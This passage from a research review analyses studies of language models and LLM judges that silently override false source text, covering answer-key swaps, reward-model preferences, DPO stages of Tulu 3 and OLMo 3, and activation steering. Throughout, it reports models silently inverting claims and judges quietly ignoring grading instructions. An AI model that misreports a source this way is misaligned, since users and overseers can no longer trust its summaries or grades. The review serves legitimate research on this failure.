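Lee and colleagues write that the problem persists as judges become more capable, but their results support this only for model size. On SciQ with random swaps, the gap grew from 42.3 points for Qwen-2.5-7B to 49.3 for the 32B model and 57.6 for the 72B. Among the Llama-3.1 models, it shrank only from 48.0 points at 8B to 41.1 at 70B.

But GPT-5 nearly solved the task. Its largest loss in any collection, with either kind of swap, was 2.8 points. GPT-5 had written the plausible false answers itself, which might have helped it in those tests, but it did almost as well with the random swaps, which it didn't make.

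Training a model to reason also greatly reduced the gap for Qwen-3-30B. On SciQ with random swaps, the gap was 49.3 points for the plain version and 13.8 for the reasoning version. On NQ-Open, it was 28.9 and 7.2. The smaller Qwen-3-4B improved much less on SciQ, from 44.3 to 40.0 points. Judges seem to benefit from reasoning only if the underlying model is good enough, although two pairs of models are too few to be sure.

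These results are hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's, because asking GPT-4o to reason increased its gap on the same questions. GPT-4o mostly used its reasoning to check the facts. Training may teach a model to use its reasoning to check what the task requires instead, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

The study includes no judge newer than GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. Its results for older judges still matter because developers have already used those judges to label data. For example, GPT-4o scored the preference data for Tulu 3. It had rubrics but no answer key, so the user's request was the only instruction in the prompt to accept a false statement.

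### Checks on judges in other studies

Sun and colleagues noticed the same problem while building their five-task experiment. One of their source datasets used an LLM judge to compare free-text answers with a key, and the judge seemed less reliable when the passage contradicted its knowledge. They had two people and GPT-4o grade 50 answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the people and 0.90 between the two people.

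The difference may come down to a few answers. If chance would produce agreement on half of them, a kappa of 0.79 corresponds to about five disagreements in 50 and a kappa of 0.90 to two or three. The researchers learned more by reading the disagreements. In one, the question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the answer key was "Yes". The passage recommended sandpaper for the decay and a few drops of motor oil for the pain. The model repeated this advice faithfully, and GPT-4o marked its answer incorrect because the methods were dangerous and wrong.

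That verdict breaks the grading instructions, but it isn't clear that the advice's falsehood caused it, because the advice is also harmful. Many of the safety-related documents in FaithConflict are likewise both false and harmful.

Sun and colleagues also warn that newer models may make worse judges, citing GPT-5.2's results on their other tasks, but they didn't test GPT-5.2 as a judge. One of those results, poor accuracy when told to ignore a passage, came from relying too much on the given text, which is the opposite of ignoring an answer key. The model's losses when told to use only the passage are more relevant. Still, Lee and colleagues' direct measurements of GPT-5 are better evidence about judging, and they suggest the opposite of the warning.

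Errors of this kind also occur with ordinary answer keys, though perhaps not often. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) used Gemini-2.5-Flash to grade answers to real search questions, then checked 30 of its verdicts by hand and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the key named an actor from the 2003 film. The answer said that the two children have no names, and the judge relied on its own knowledge and accepted it.

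One error in 30 is compatible with a true error rate from about 0.1% to 17%. It is also weak evidence of how the judge treats false keys, since most of the 30 keys were presumably right. Baan and colleagues consider the quality of the keys a bigger problem than the judge. An automatic classifier marked about 30% of their questions as time-sensitive, and an answer that was right when someone wrote the key may since have become wrong. False keys therefore occur in ordinary testing, not only when researchers plant them.

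### Whether a judge should accept a false key

Lee and colleagues argue that a judge's job in this setting is to compare the answer with the key it receives, whatever it has learned elsewhere. They accept that their keys can look implausible. One key names Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, and a reader might object that a good judge should reject it, since a human examiner would assume a misprint and ask someone. Lee and colleagues add that a key can legitimately differ from a judge's knowledge because facts change over time and vary by region, and some datasets are deliberately counterfactual.

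The reply is convincing for fidelity tasks, where a judge that rejects 1067 has graded the wrong thing, but less so for tests meant to measure whether models know the truth. If the key is wrong, a judge that passes the true answer scores that question more accurately. The answer about the unnamed children in *The Cat in the Hat* may be such a case, since it rested on a sensible reading of the question.

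Even then, the person running the test can't tell from the final score which questions the judge graded by its own standard. A judge that sets the key aside without saying so makes the score unreliable, just as silent override makes a document unreliable. It would be better for the judge to grade by the key and flag the key as doubtful. The standard template prevented this because it allowed only a single letter, with no other text. Some of the verdicts counted as failures might have been useful warnings if the judge had been able to give the grade and the doubt separately.

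We also don't know how people would grade the same material. The researchers checked by hand that every pairing had the right label, but they didn't ask independent graders to grade answers against the false keys under the same instructions. Some people would probably have marked the Bing Russell answer wrong too.

### From answer keys to summaries and other texts

Lee and colleagues tested only question answering, and they say their results don't establish the same failure in summarisation or other tasks. The failure might be less likely in transcription, because a request to transcribe a letter makes the standard clearer than a question like "Who is Mowgli's main enemy?", which sounds like a request for the truth. It might be more likely in summarisation, because the judge has to find the relevant line in a whole document instead of reading a key that is a few words long.

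ContextualJudgeBench, the best-known benchmark for judges that grade against a document, doesn't settle this. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) built it for *Does Context Matter?* from 2,000 pairs of responses, each with a supporting text. The judge has to pick the better response based on, in order of priority, whether declining to answer was justified, faithfulness to the text, completeness and conciseness. It sees each pair in both orders and scores only if it is right both times, so guessing would score 25%.

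The best judge, OpenAI's o1, averaged 55.3%. On faithfulness, it scored 84.4% for answers to questions and 59.2% for summaries, while GPT-4o scored 68.0% and 50.8% respectively. The source texts for the summaries were about four times as long, which probably explains some of the difference. MiniCheck-7B, a small specialised model, scored 70.4% on summaries, higher than o1.

Xu and colleagues treat the supporting text as a trusted source, and none of the benchmark's eight parts is built around false texts, so the results don't show whether judges penalise faithful reports of errors. Judges often misjudge the fidelity of summaries even when the test isn't designed to make the source contradict what they know. Some faithful summaries of a false document will therefore lose marks even if the judge doesn't notice that the document is false.

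Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, asked nine models to turn small sets of structured data into sentences. The data came from questions about local Czech and Slovak topics. Each set had a true version, a false version with names, places or dates replaced by others of the same type, and a fictional version with invented ones. LLM judges then rated each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the data.

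On matched items, Kimi K3 rated texts based on false data 0.05 points lower than texts based on true data. For DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, the gap was 0.18 points. Both judges rated the same texts, so the difference between the gaps must come from the judges. DeepSeek's ratings also matched human ratings less closely than Kimi's did. If the researchers had used only DeepSeek, they would have concluded that the writing models were noticeably less faithful to false data.

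Kimi K3 was also biased. On 648 texts that people had rated, it scored true data 0.35 points higher than people did, fictional data 0.25 points higher and false data 0.16 points higher. Relative to people, it therefore penalized false data by about 0.19 points compared with true data, which is small on a five-point scale and much milder than the wholesale rejections on SciQ.

Disbelief may not be the main cause. About half of the 0.19 points also appeared for the fictional data, which used invented names that contradict nothing a judge has learned. When asked to classify the sentences, the judges couldn't reliably tell which were false, and they didn't penalise the ones they took to be false any more than people did. Unusual combinations of names and dates may just be harder to check. Telling the judges which data were false raised DeepSeek's scores but reduced its agreement with people,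 and it made almost no difference to Kimi K3.

The topics were also deliberately obscure. The writing models classified the data as true, false or fictional with 33% to 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. The tests with famous names and stable facts suggest that a judge should find it easiest to follow the source on obscure topics like these. But the study also includes some better-known events. One model, given data that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, wrote the real year, 1620. Kochelka and colleagues list this among the errors in their analysis of Kimi K3's annotations.

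Qwen-2.5-32B also provides some indirect evidence on summaries, because it was both one of the 13 judges in the swapped-key experiment and Zahraei and colleagues' judge for FaithConflict. In the swapped-key experiment, it passed only 23.3% of the SciQ answers that matched a randomly swapped key, but 82.6% of those that matched a plausible swapped key. As a judge of summaries, it agreed with the human majority on all 100 outputs in the check.

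FaithConflict's instructions warned the judge that claims might be false, but a similar warning did little for GPT-4o when the answer keys were plausible. The type of verdict may have mattered more. The FaithConflict judge had to say whether a summary reported, hedged or reversed the document's claim, so it never had to call a false statement "correct". Nobody has compared the two kinds of verdict on the same material, and none of these studies had a judge grade a transcription or translation that preserved a famous error such as the letter's 1067.

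## What reward models prefer, and how far such a preference can move a trained model

LLM judges mostly influence training through the reward models that learn from their labels. Zahraei and colleagues tested one such model, the released Tulu 3 8B reward model, on responses to the documents in FaithConflict. Here, "prefers" means only that the reward model gives a response a higher score.

### Scores for faithful and unfaithful responses

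For each of the 940 items, the researchers used fixed templates to write a faithful and an unfaithful summary of the document, and a faithful and an unfaithful answer to a question about it, which made 1,880 comparisons. The templates were meant to keep length, tone and fluency the same, so that any difference in score would come from how the response treated the claim.

The reward model scored the faithful response higher in about 85% of the comparisons, so it doesn't generally reward overriding a source. But the results varied widely by topic. In the table, the score gap is the faithful response's score minus the unfaithful one's. The row for social bias combines two sets of items.

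| Topic | Comparisons | Average score gap | Faithful response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested questions | 612 | +3.23 | 97.4% |
| Harder mathematics | 282 | +2.11 | 95.7% |
| Other mathematics | 110 | +0.99 | 84.5% |
| Social bias | 564 | +0.93 | 85.8% |
| Scientific misinformation | 104 | +0.60 | 68.3% |
| Health and safety misinformation | 104 | +0.10 | 50.0% |
| Plain facts | 104 | −1.06 | 23.1% |

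For plain facts, the reward model preferred the unfaithful response more than three-quarters of the time. This is the category closest to the archivist's letter, where the date is wrong but harmless. Across facts and mathematics combined, the model preferred the faithful response 78.0% of the time. The reversal for facts isn't visible in that figure because mathematics makes up about four-fifths of the comparisons.

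The result for facts comes from only 52 documents, each used in two formats. Even if each document counts as a single observation, the true rate of preferring the faithful response is probably between 14% and 36%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Fidelity scores higher in 78.6% of comparisons across the three categories of misinformation and bias combined. Zahraei and colleagues describe the preference on this safety-related content as roughly four times weaker than on contested questions, based on average score gaps (0.78 and 3.23), not percentages.

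One interpretation of the table is that each score is credit for fidelity plus credit for truth. Contested questions have no settled answer, so their gap of 3.23 would be credit for fidelity alone. If the credit for fidelity is the same on every topic, the credit for truth must be about 4.3 points on plain facts, where the gap is −1.06, but only about 1.1 points on the harder mathematics. That difference would make sense if the reward model had learned the facts but often failed to detect that the mathematics was wrong.

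The assumption is crude because the topics also differ in other ways. Scoring responses to the matching true documents would test it. A faithful report of a true document earns credit for both fidelity and correctness, so on plain facts it should win by about 7.5 points.

### Real outputs instead of templates

Zahraei and colleagues also ran the comparison on outputs that models had written. They paired faithful and unfaithful outputs from the same model, using their LLM judge to classify each output. On safety-related topics, the preference for fidelity disappeared. Unfaithful outputs scored 0.07 points higher overall, and 0.14 points higher when the researchers compared outputs from the same training step. Neither difference was statistically significant.

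They then scored outputs from successive steps of two DPO runs, again on safety-related topics. For OLMo 3 7B, an openly documented model from the same institute as Tulu 3, unfaithful outputs scored 0.40 to 0.50 points higher than faithful ones at all eight steps, and every difference was significant. For Tulu 3 8B, unfaithful outputs scored 0.12 to 0.23 points higher at all ten steps, but only four of the differences were significant. On contested questions, faithful outputs scored higher throughout both runs.

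The researchers think the two methods disagree because the unfaithful templates are cruder than real unfaithful outputs, which are often fluent, well-organised corrections that the reward model scores highly for their quality. This explanation weakens the case for the templates, which were meant to hold quality constant. If the unfaithful templates read worse, part of the apparent preference for fidelity may be a preference for better writing.

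Zahraei and colleagues still treat the template results as their main ones because those are better controlled, and they don't claim that the reward model prefers unfaithful responses on safety-related topics. That choice is reasonable for isolating the effect of the claim, but the real outputs are at least as relevant for predicting what training will do, because a reward model scores real outputs during training. If corrections tend to be better written, a reward for good writing will make corrections more common even if the reward doesn't depend on truth.

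Zahraei and colleagues report no comparison of real outputs for plain facts, so the reversal there depends on the templates. The scores are also only indirect evidence of how Tulu 3 learned, because DPO trains on preference pairs directly and the reward model shows only roughly what a model learns from them. Zahraei and colleagues accept that a different training method could have produced the same preference from the same data, so the scores can't show that DPO itself is at fault.

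### What the benchmarks for reward models cover

Developers could catch such a preference before training if the standard tests of reward models measured it. The most relevant test is *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). It tests reward models on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. Each of its 1,485 items is a pair of answers, and a reward model passes an item if it scores the better answer higher.

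In 184 of the pairs, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o write some of the documents to contradict the right answer. One question is which mountain is the highest in Great Britain. Some documents name Ben Nevis, and four planted ones name "Mount Glencoe". The chosen answer gives Ben Nevis and points out that the four documents are wrong, while the rejected answer gives Mount Glencoe.

That is the right choice for a question about the world, and the chosen answer also discloses its disagreement with the sources. But the benchmark has no matching set in which the user wants to know what a false document says. A reward model that always favoured the truth could do very well on these 184 pairs, and the benchmark would not test how it scores an accurate summary of the pages about Mount Glencoe.

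*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of task, with 1,865 prompts, most of them from real users. In most of its six categories, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The categories are factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. None is designed to test fidelity to a supplied text. The benchmark is still in use, for example in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which compares methods for guiding LLM judges.

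For the factuality category, GPT-4o sorted responses into accurate and inaccurate ones, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of each set of four. Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. Some of the real users may have pasted in a text with mistakes and asked for a summary. A faithful summary of such a text could have been labeled accurate or inaccurate, depending on how the two models applied the word "accurate", or the item could have been discarded.

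They did notice a similar conflict in the category for precise instructions, which adds constraints such as "Answer without the letter u" to ordinary questions. They couldn't say in general whether a poor answer that obeys the constraint is better than a good answer that breaks it. So they took all four responses to a prompt from the same model, to keep quality similar, and removed the constraints that harmed quality most. This makes the benchmark fairer, but it leaves out cases where following the instruction makes an answer look worse, just as copying the date 1067 looks worse to someone checking dates.

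The scores suggest that reward models learn factuality better than precise instruction following from Tulu 3's preference data. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models on that data, and the best of those that started from Tulu 3's 8-billion-parameter supervised model scored 74.3% on factuality but only 35.6% on precise instructions. Those instructions concern things like letters and emojis, so the low score doesn't measure fidelity. But a reward model that detects factual errors and often overlooks instructions would probably behave as the Tulu 3 reward model did on plain facts.

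### From a difference in scores to a share of outputs

Even a small preference can change a model's behaviour a great deal, depending on how tightly training holds the model to its starting point. The earlier formula for P, known as the Bradley-Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a preference. For outputs A and B, it can also be written as

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The average gap of 3.23 on contested questions corresponds to a 96% chance that the labeller the reward model has learned to imitate would pick the faithful response. On plain facts, the gap of −1.06 corresponds to a 26% chance. These probabilities don't measure how often a language model trained on the scores will write each kind of output.

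For that, one needs the goal of the training. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, reinforcement learning from a reward model tries to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the outputs y that the trained model writes. It is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as the model moves away from π₀. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement.

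*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible model under this goal. For a single prompt, one varies the probability of each output while keeping the total at 1. At the maximum, every output y satisfies

r(y) − β · (log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0,

where λ is a constant that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Solving for π(y) gives

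π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the same for every output. Training therefore keeps the starting model's probabilities but multiplies each one by a factor that depends on the reward. Dividing the result for A by the result for B removes Z:

π(A) / π(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) · e^((r(A) − r(B))/β).

So the odds of A against B change by a factor of e^(reward difference / β). Suppose a model silently corrects the archivist's letter in 5% of its transcriptions and copies 1067 faithfully in the rest. The starting odds of a correction are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. If every correction scores one point higher than every faithful copy, and β is 1, the odds rise by a factor of 2.72 to about 0.143, so the model corrects the letter in 12.5% of its transcriptions. At β = 0.3, the factor is about 28 and the model corrects about 60%. The table also shows the results if the faithful copy scores one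 point higher.

| β | Change in the odds | Corrections, if correcting earns 1 point more | Corrections, if copying earns 1 point more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 12.5% | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 28 times | 60% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 99.9% | almost none |
| 0.05 | 485 million times | almost all | almost none |

A one-point advantage is about what the Tulu 3 reward model gave to unfaithful responses on plain facts. The lower values of β are also realistic, since Malik and colleagues mostly set β to 0.05 when they used reward models to train Tulu 3 8B. At that setting, an advantage of only 0.15 points would raise the share of corrections from 5% to half. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that as β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the starting model.

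These figures show where training would end if it continued until no further improvement was possible. Developers stop much earlier, and Malik and colleagues kept the best intermediate version from each run. The size of a point also differs between reward models, so the same β may be strict for one and loose for another. The formula is better for predicting the direction of change, and how quickly small preferences could matter, than for predicting how any particular model will behave.

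The same arithmetic applies to DPO, because Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from this formula. DPO uses labellers' preferences instead of scores. If labellers pick the correction in 73% of otherwise similar pairs, that has the same effect as a one-point advantage in score.

### How overriding could grow when the reward favours fidelity

Tulu 3's behaviour matches the reward model's scores on plain facts. The reward model favours correction there, and the rate of faithful summaries of false facts fell from 94.2% after supervised training to 67.3% in the final 8B model. The rate hardly changed for false mathematics, where the reward model favours fidelity. On social bias, the reward model favours fidelity in 86% of comparisons, which should have made faithful summaries more common, but their rate fell from 90.8% to 50.0%.

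The answer may partly be that the template scores overstate the preference, since it vanished or reversed for real outputs on safety-related topics. But even if reward models do prefer fidelity on average, overriding could grow in several ways.

#### A minority of documents that favour correction

A reward that favours fidelity on average can still make a model correct more often, because it may favour correction on some documents. Suppose a model corrects each of 100 letters 5% of the time. For 80 of them the faithful copy earns one point more than the correction, and for the other 20 it earns one point less, so on average the reward favours fidelity by 0.6 points. At β = 0.3, the share of corrections falls to 0.2% for the 80 letters and rises to 60% for the 20. The overall share rises from 5% to 12%, because it could fall by at most 5 percentage points on the 80 letters but rise by up to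 95 on the 20.

This works only if the model can distinguish the two kinds of letter, for instance because the 20 contain famous errors. If it can't, it has to treat all the letters alike, and training follows the average reward. Corrections then become more common only if their advantage on the 20 letters is large enough to outweigh the advantage of copying on the other 80. For example, if copying scores half a point higher on each of the 80 letters and correcting scores four points higher on each of the 20, correcting scores 0.4 points higher on average, even though the faithful copy wins 80% of the comparisons.

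DPO can't respond to large margins in this way, because its pairs record which output won but not by how much. It does give more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Once the model favours the faithful output by two points on DPO's implicit scale, a pair that favours correction gets a weight of 0.88 and a pair that favours fidelity gets 0.12. This weighting doesn't let a minority of pairs reverse the model's preference. If 88% of similar pairs favour fidelity and 12% favour correction, their effects cancel out at that two-point margin, where the model still prefers the faithful output.

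If a minority of documents is responsible, overriding should increase on the documents where the correction scores higher, and fidelity should hold steady or improve on the rest. Tulu 3's results for facts and mathematics fit this prediction, but its results for social bias don't.

Zahraei and colleagues propose a version with large margins for harmful content, in which a model is penalised far more for repeating a harmful claim than for summarising a document badly. The template scores give this little support, because faithful responses on social bias scored higher on average, so any severe penalties were too rare or too small to outweigh the rest. Even a severe penalty could affect a DPO-trained model only through labels that don't record severity.

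#### Fidelity tasks missing from the data

The formula for the best possible model applies to each prompt separately, but training uses a limited set of prompts. If none of them asks for a faithful version of a text that contains errors, the training objective includes no reward for such tasks, and its β term does not directly keep the model close to its starting point on them. The model's behaviour on these tasks then depends on how it generalises from other tasks.

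The reward model has the same problem, since it has to score a kind of output that labellers didn't compare in its training data. Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved models less when its prompts differed from those used to train the reward model. Two reward models trained only on another preference dataset, Skywork's, produced Tulu models that averaged 57.0 and 58.5 on nine tests, none of which measured fidelity. Nine reward models whose training data included the matching prompts produced averages from 59.5 to 60.7. The model they all started from scored 54.1.

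Missing data alone does not push a model towards correction. If it were the only cause, scores would vary erratically with the wording of a request and from one reward model to another, and adding fairly few well-labelled examples would improve them a lot. The Tulu 3 scores look more systematic, with 97.4% in favour of fidelity on contested questions and 23.1% on plain facts. Gaps in the data may have allowed this pattern, but something else must have produced it.

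#### Habits from other tasks

One candidate is the many questions with false premises, such as the one about Harold's father, for which labellers rightly reward a correction. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on such questions can also change how it transcribes a letter that contains the same mistake. The formula doesn't predict this, because it assumes the model can set its behaviour for each prompt independently.

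If this spillover occurs, overriding could grow even if the reward model scores fidelity tasks perfectly. The effect should be strongest when a request resembles a question and weakest when it is plainly for an exact copy. Removing prompts with false premises from the training data should reduce it, even if the data on fidelity tasks stays the same. Most of the resulting corrections should be open, since answering a mistaken question well includes telling the user about the mistake.

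The FaithConflict summaries of false facts and mathematics give mixed support to the last prediction. The prediction fits Claude Sonnet 4.6's visible corrections but not GPT-4o's silent inversions. Spillover from correcting questions also doesn't readily explain the fall in faithful reports of social bias. Training to avoid harmful content is a more obvious source of that fall.

The failure to separate tasks could also come from the reward model. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing the problem statement from reasoning tasks barely changed reward scores, while changing numbers in the solution or disrupting its steps had a much larger effect. A reward model that depends so little on the prompt couldn't tell whether the archivist wanted a transcription or the real date, and it couldn't check the transcription against the letter.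 But a worked solution often makes the problem fairly clear, so reward models may depend more on the prompt in other tasks.

The Tulu 3 reward model's results on two kinds of task are both consistent with a preference for true answers. In Jin and colleagues' *RAG-RewardBench*, when the user wanted a true answer and some documents were false, it preferred the better answer in 65.8% of pairs. When the task was to report what a false document said about plain facts, it preferred the unfaithful response in 76.9%. A reward model that distinguished the tasks should favour truth in the first case and fidelity in the second. The two sets differ in too many ways for a close comparison, since the answers in *RAG-RewardBench* are real outputs and can differ in quality as well as truth.

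A cleaner test would have a reward model score the same two lines, one with 1067 and one with 1066, first for a request to transcribe the letter and then for a request to give the year of the battle. Only the order within each request matters, because adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best possible model, as Rafailov and colleagues show. If the order is the same for both requests, the reward model is failing to separate the tasks. If the order reverses but a model trained on those scores still writes 1066 in its transcriptions, the problem arises in how the language model generalises. Zahraei and colleagues' figures can't be used to distinguish these cases, because both of their formats asked for the document's content and they combined the results.

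## Training experiments that change the signal and measure the model

A reward model's scores show which outputs training might encourage. To find out what training does to a model, researchers have to compare versions of it that were trained differently. Versions that developers have already released are the easiest to compare, but they differ in several ways at once. Changing one part of the training while keeping the rest the same gives stronger evidence.

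### Released models at successive stages

The developers of Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 published versions of their models from three stages of training: supervised tuning on example answers, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last stage, a program checks each answer (to a maths problem, for example) and rewards the model if it passes. Zahraei and colleagues measured the FaithGap after each stage, in percentage points:

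| Model | All documents: supervised | All: DPO | All: reinforcement | Facts and maths: supervised | Facts and maths: DPO | Facts and maths: reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 | 6.1 | 21.0 | 15.7 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 5.7 | 21.0 | 19.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 9.7 | 13.7 | 15.3 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 | 17.8 | 26.2 | 23.8 |

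The overall gap widened at DPO in all four models, and reinforcement learning then changed it by less than 4 points. At DPO, Tulu 3 70B's rate of faithful summaries fell from 92.9% to 65.5% for documents it should disagree with, but only from 97.1% to 96.7% for documents it should agree with, so a general decline in summarising doesn't explain the wider gap.

Most of the growth came from safety-related documents, where the same model's gap rose from 7.5 to 63.4 points. The gap grew less on facts and mathematics, but it grew in every model.

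#### DPO's share of the gap

Tulu 3 70B's gap was 7.4 times as large after DPO as before it, and DPO added 27.0 of the final 31.2 points. Zahraei and colleagues point out that the ratio exaggerates DPO's share because the model enters DPO with the earlier gap already in place. The ratio also depends heavily on the small starting gap. If the supervised model had started with a gap of 2.1 points and DPO had added the same 27.0, the ratio would have been almost 14.

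To separate the contributions of supervised tuning and DPO, they reran these first two stages for an 8B model. The gap was 9.7 points after supervised tuning, and DPO added 12.1. From this and a second run, they conclude that supervised tuning alone produces about 40 to 45% of the final gap. But in the released models, the share already present before DPO ranges from 13% for Tulu 3 70B to 50% for OLMo 3 32B. The 40 to 45% estimate also includes any gap the pretrained model already had, which they didn't measure.

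#### From hedging to silent inversion

On safety-related documents, Tulu 3 70B silently inverted 6.2% of claims after supervised tuning and 46.9% after DPO, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. Zahraei and colleagues describe this as a shift from visible hedging to silent inversion and write that DPO trains away the hedges. The figures don't quite fit that description, because inversion was already more common than hedging before DPO, and hedging increased after it.

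Runs without a system prompt fit better. In those runs, hedging rose from 5.7% to 8.8%, while inversion rose from 3.9% to 27.2%. But the share of summaries that openly labelled the claim false also rose, from zero to 17.4%.

For plain errors in facts and mathematics, DPO increased both silent inversion and open labelling, but open labelling, which shows the reader that the model disagrees, grew more. The 70B model labelled none of the false claims after supervised tuning and 16.9% after DPO, while its silent inversions rose from 0.4% to 6.9%.

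#### A check on the model's preferences

Zahraei and colleagues also measured how OLMo 3 7B's preference for faithful over unfaithful summaries changed during training. They sampled 128 summaries of each document from the final model, sorted them into faithful and unfaithful, and calculated the probability that each earlier version of the model assigned to them. On average, every version assigned higher probability to the faithful summaries. This preference weakened during DPO for safety-related documents. For facts and mathematics, it hardly weakened and ended stronger than in the pretrained model.

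That result is hard to reconcile with the rise in the same model's FaithGap on facts and mathematics, from 9.7 points after supervised tuning to 15.3 in the final version. Document selection may explain the difference. The analysis included only documents for which the final model had produced both faithful and unfaithful summaries, so it left out any document that the model always summarized unfaithfully.

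Comparing stages can show when the gap grew, but each stage has its own prompts, examples and algorithm. Finding the cause requires changing one of them.

### Removing the safety examples

Zahraei and colleagues first changed the training data. Using the published Tulu 3 method, they trained two versions of the pretrained Llama-3.1 8B, one on all the data and one without the examples that a classifier had marked as safety-related. After DPO, the full version averaged 80.1 on safety tests and the filtered version averaged 48.4. General ability fell less, from 64.3 to 59.1.

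The FaithGap hardly changed overall, because it moved in opposite directions on different topics:

| Training | Safety-related | Facts and maths | Contested | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| Supervised, safety data removed | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| DPO, all data | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| DPO, safety data removed | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

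Even on safety-related documents, removing the safety data closed less than a fifth of the gap after DPO. The classifier may have missed some examples, or the remaining preference pairs may discourage the same claims for other reasons, such as because they are false.

For plain errors in facts and mathematics, DPO widened the gap by 10.8 points with the safety data and by 14.7 points without it. The safety data therefore can't be the main reason models override plain errors more after DPO.

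Stored knowledge can't be the whole explanation for the gap on these topics either, although Zahraei and colleagues attribute the gap to it and not to alignment training. The model presumably knew much the same facts before and after DPO, so something in preference training must have made it act on them more often. The ordinary preference pairs are an obvious candidate, since GPT-4o scored many of them for truthfulness and honesty, but this experiment kept those pairs, so it didn't test their effect.

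Removing safety data may make plain errors worse, but this is much less certain. The rise from 20.8 to 25.0 points is about 10 of the 248 document pairs, which could be chance. The Tulu 3 developers' own 8B models differ in the other direction. After supervised tuning, the gap on facts and mathematics was 6.1 points for the usual version and zero for a version trained without safety data.

### Preference pairs that favour the faithful summary

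A more direct test changes which summary the training data prefers. Zahraei and colleagues ran DPO on the released Tulu 3 8B supervised fine-tuning checkpoint, using 1,119 new pairs. In each pair, the chosen output was a faithful summary of a document the model should disagree with, and the rejected output was an unfaithful one. They filtered the pairs with a small reward model built to score faithfulness.

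Without a system prompt, the FaithGap was 21.6 points for the released DPO model and 10.7 for the retrained model. Faithfulness to documents the model should agree with rose slightly, from 95.7% to 97.4%, so the smaller gap isn't due to worse summaries of those documents.

The improvement came almost entirely from safety-related documents, where the rate of faithful summaries rose from 55.2% to 85.0%. The new pairs made almost no difference for false facts and mathematics. The retrained model scored 82.7% on these, compared with about 82% for the released model, a figure inferred from its overall rate and its rates on the other topics. Zahraei and colleagues write that the remaining gap is concentrated where the problem had been strongest, but facts and mathematics now have the lowest rate of faithful summaries.

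The comparison also lacks a control. The released model was trained with DPO on about 271,000 ordinary pairs, while the retrained model was trained only on the 1,119 new ones. Before any preference training, the supervised model was already faithful to 86.0% of the safety-related documents, about the same as the retrained model's 85.0%. Leaving out the ordinary pairs might therefore explain the whole improvement. Running DPO on 1,119 ordinary pairs, or adding the new pairs to the full set, could test this.

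Zahraei and colleagues didn't test the retrained model's safety or general ability, and they warn that the improvement may have come with a decline in either.

#### Steering without training

They also tried to change a model's behaviour by altering its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In Gemma 3 27B, they compared the activations for true and false versions of 82 documents about social bias, health and science. A single direction accounted for 75.6% of the variation in the differences. Pushing the activations along a corresponding direction in an earlier layer raised the share of faithful summaries from 76% to 93% on 100 documents. In a finer test on fewer documents, the effect collapsed when they pushed about twice as hard as was best.

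Removing the direction altogether raised the number of faithful summaries from 18 to 28 in a hand-picked set of 30. This result is shakier because the researchers say they picked documents whose summaries had been unfaithful, yet their keyword-based scoring passed 18 of the 30 before they changed anything. On another subset, an LLM judge found that the intervention repaired 4 of 6 failures.

The direction seems to separate words used to report a source, such as "according", from words used to object to it, such as "despite" and "unfortunately". The experiment shows that a fairly simple internal change can affect whether the model overrides a document, but not how training produced the behaviour. None of the 82 documents involved plain facts or mathematics.

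### Training models to follow a text they should doubt

Other researchers have trained models to accept text that contradicts what they know, usually so that the models will answer questions from retrieved documents. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) altered facts about popular subjects and wrote passages based on the altered facts. In one item, the passages describe the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and name Željko Komšić as president of the United States. The question is who is head of state in Moore's country. The chosen answer uses the passages to reach Komšić, and the rejected answer gives Charles III.

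The table shows how often four models gave the passage's answer to questions involving a single altered fact. The middle column is for models trained to imitate the chosen answers without seeing the rejected ones.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

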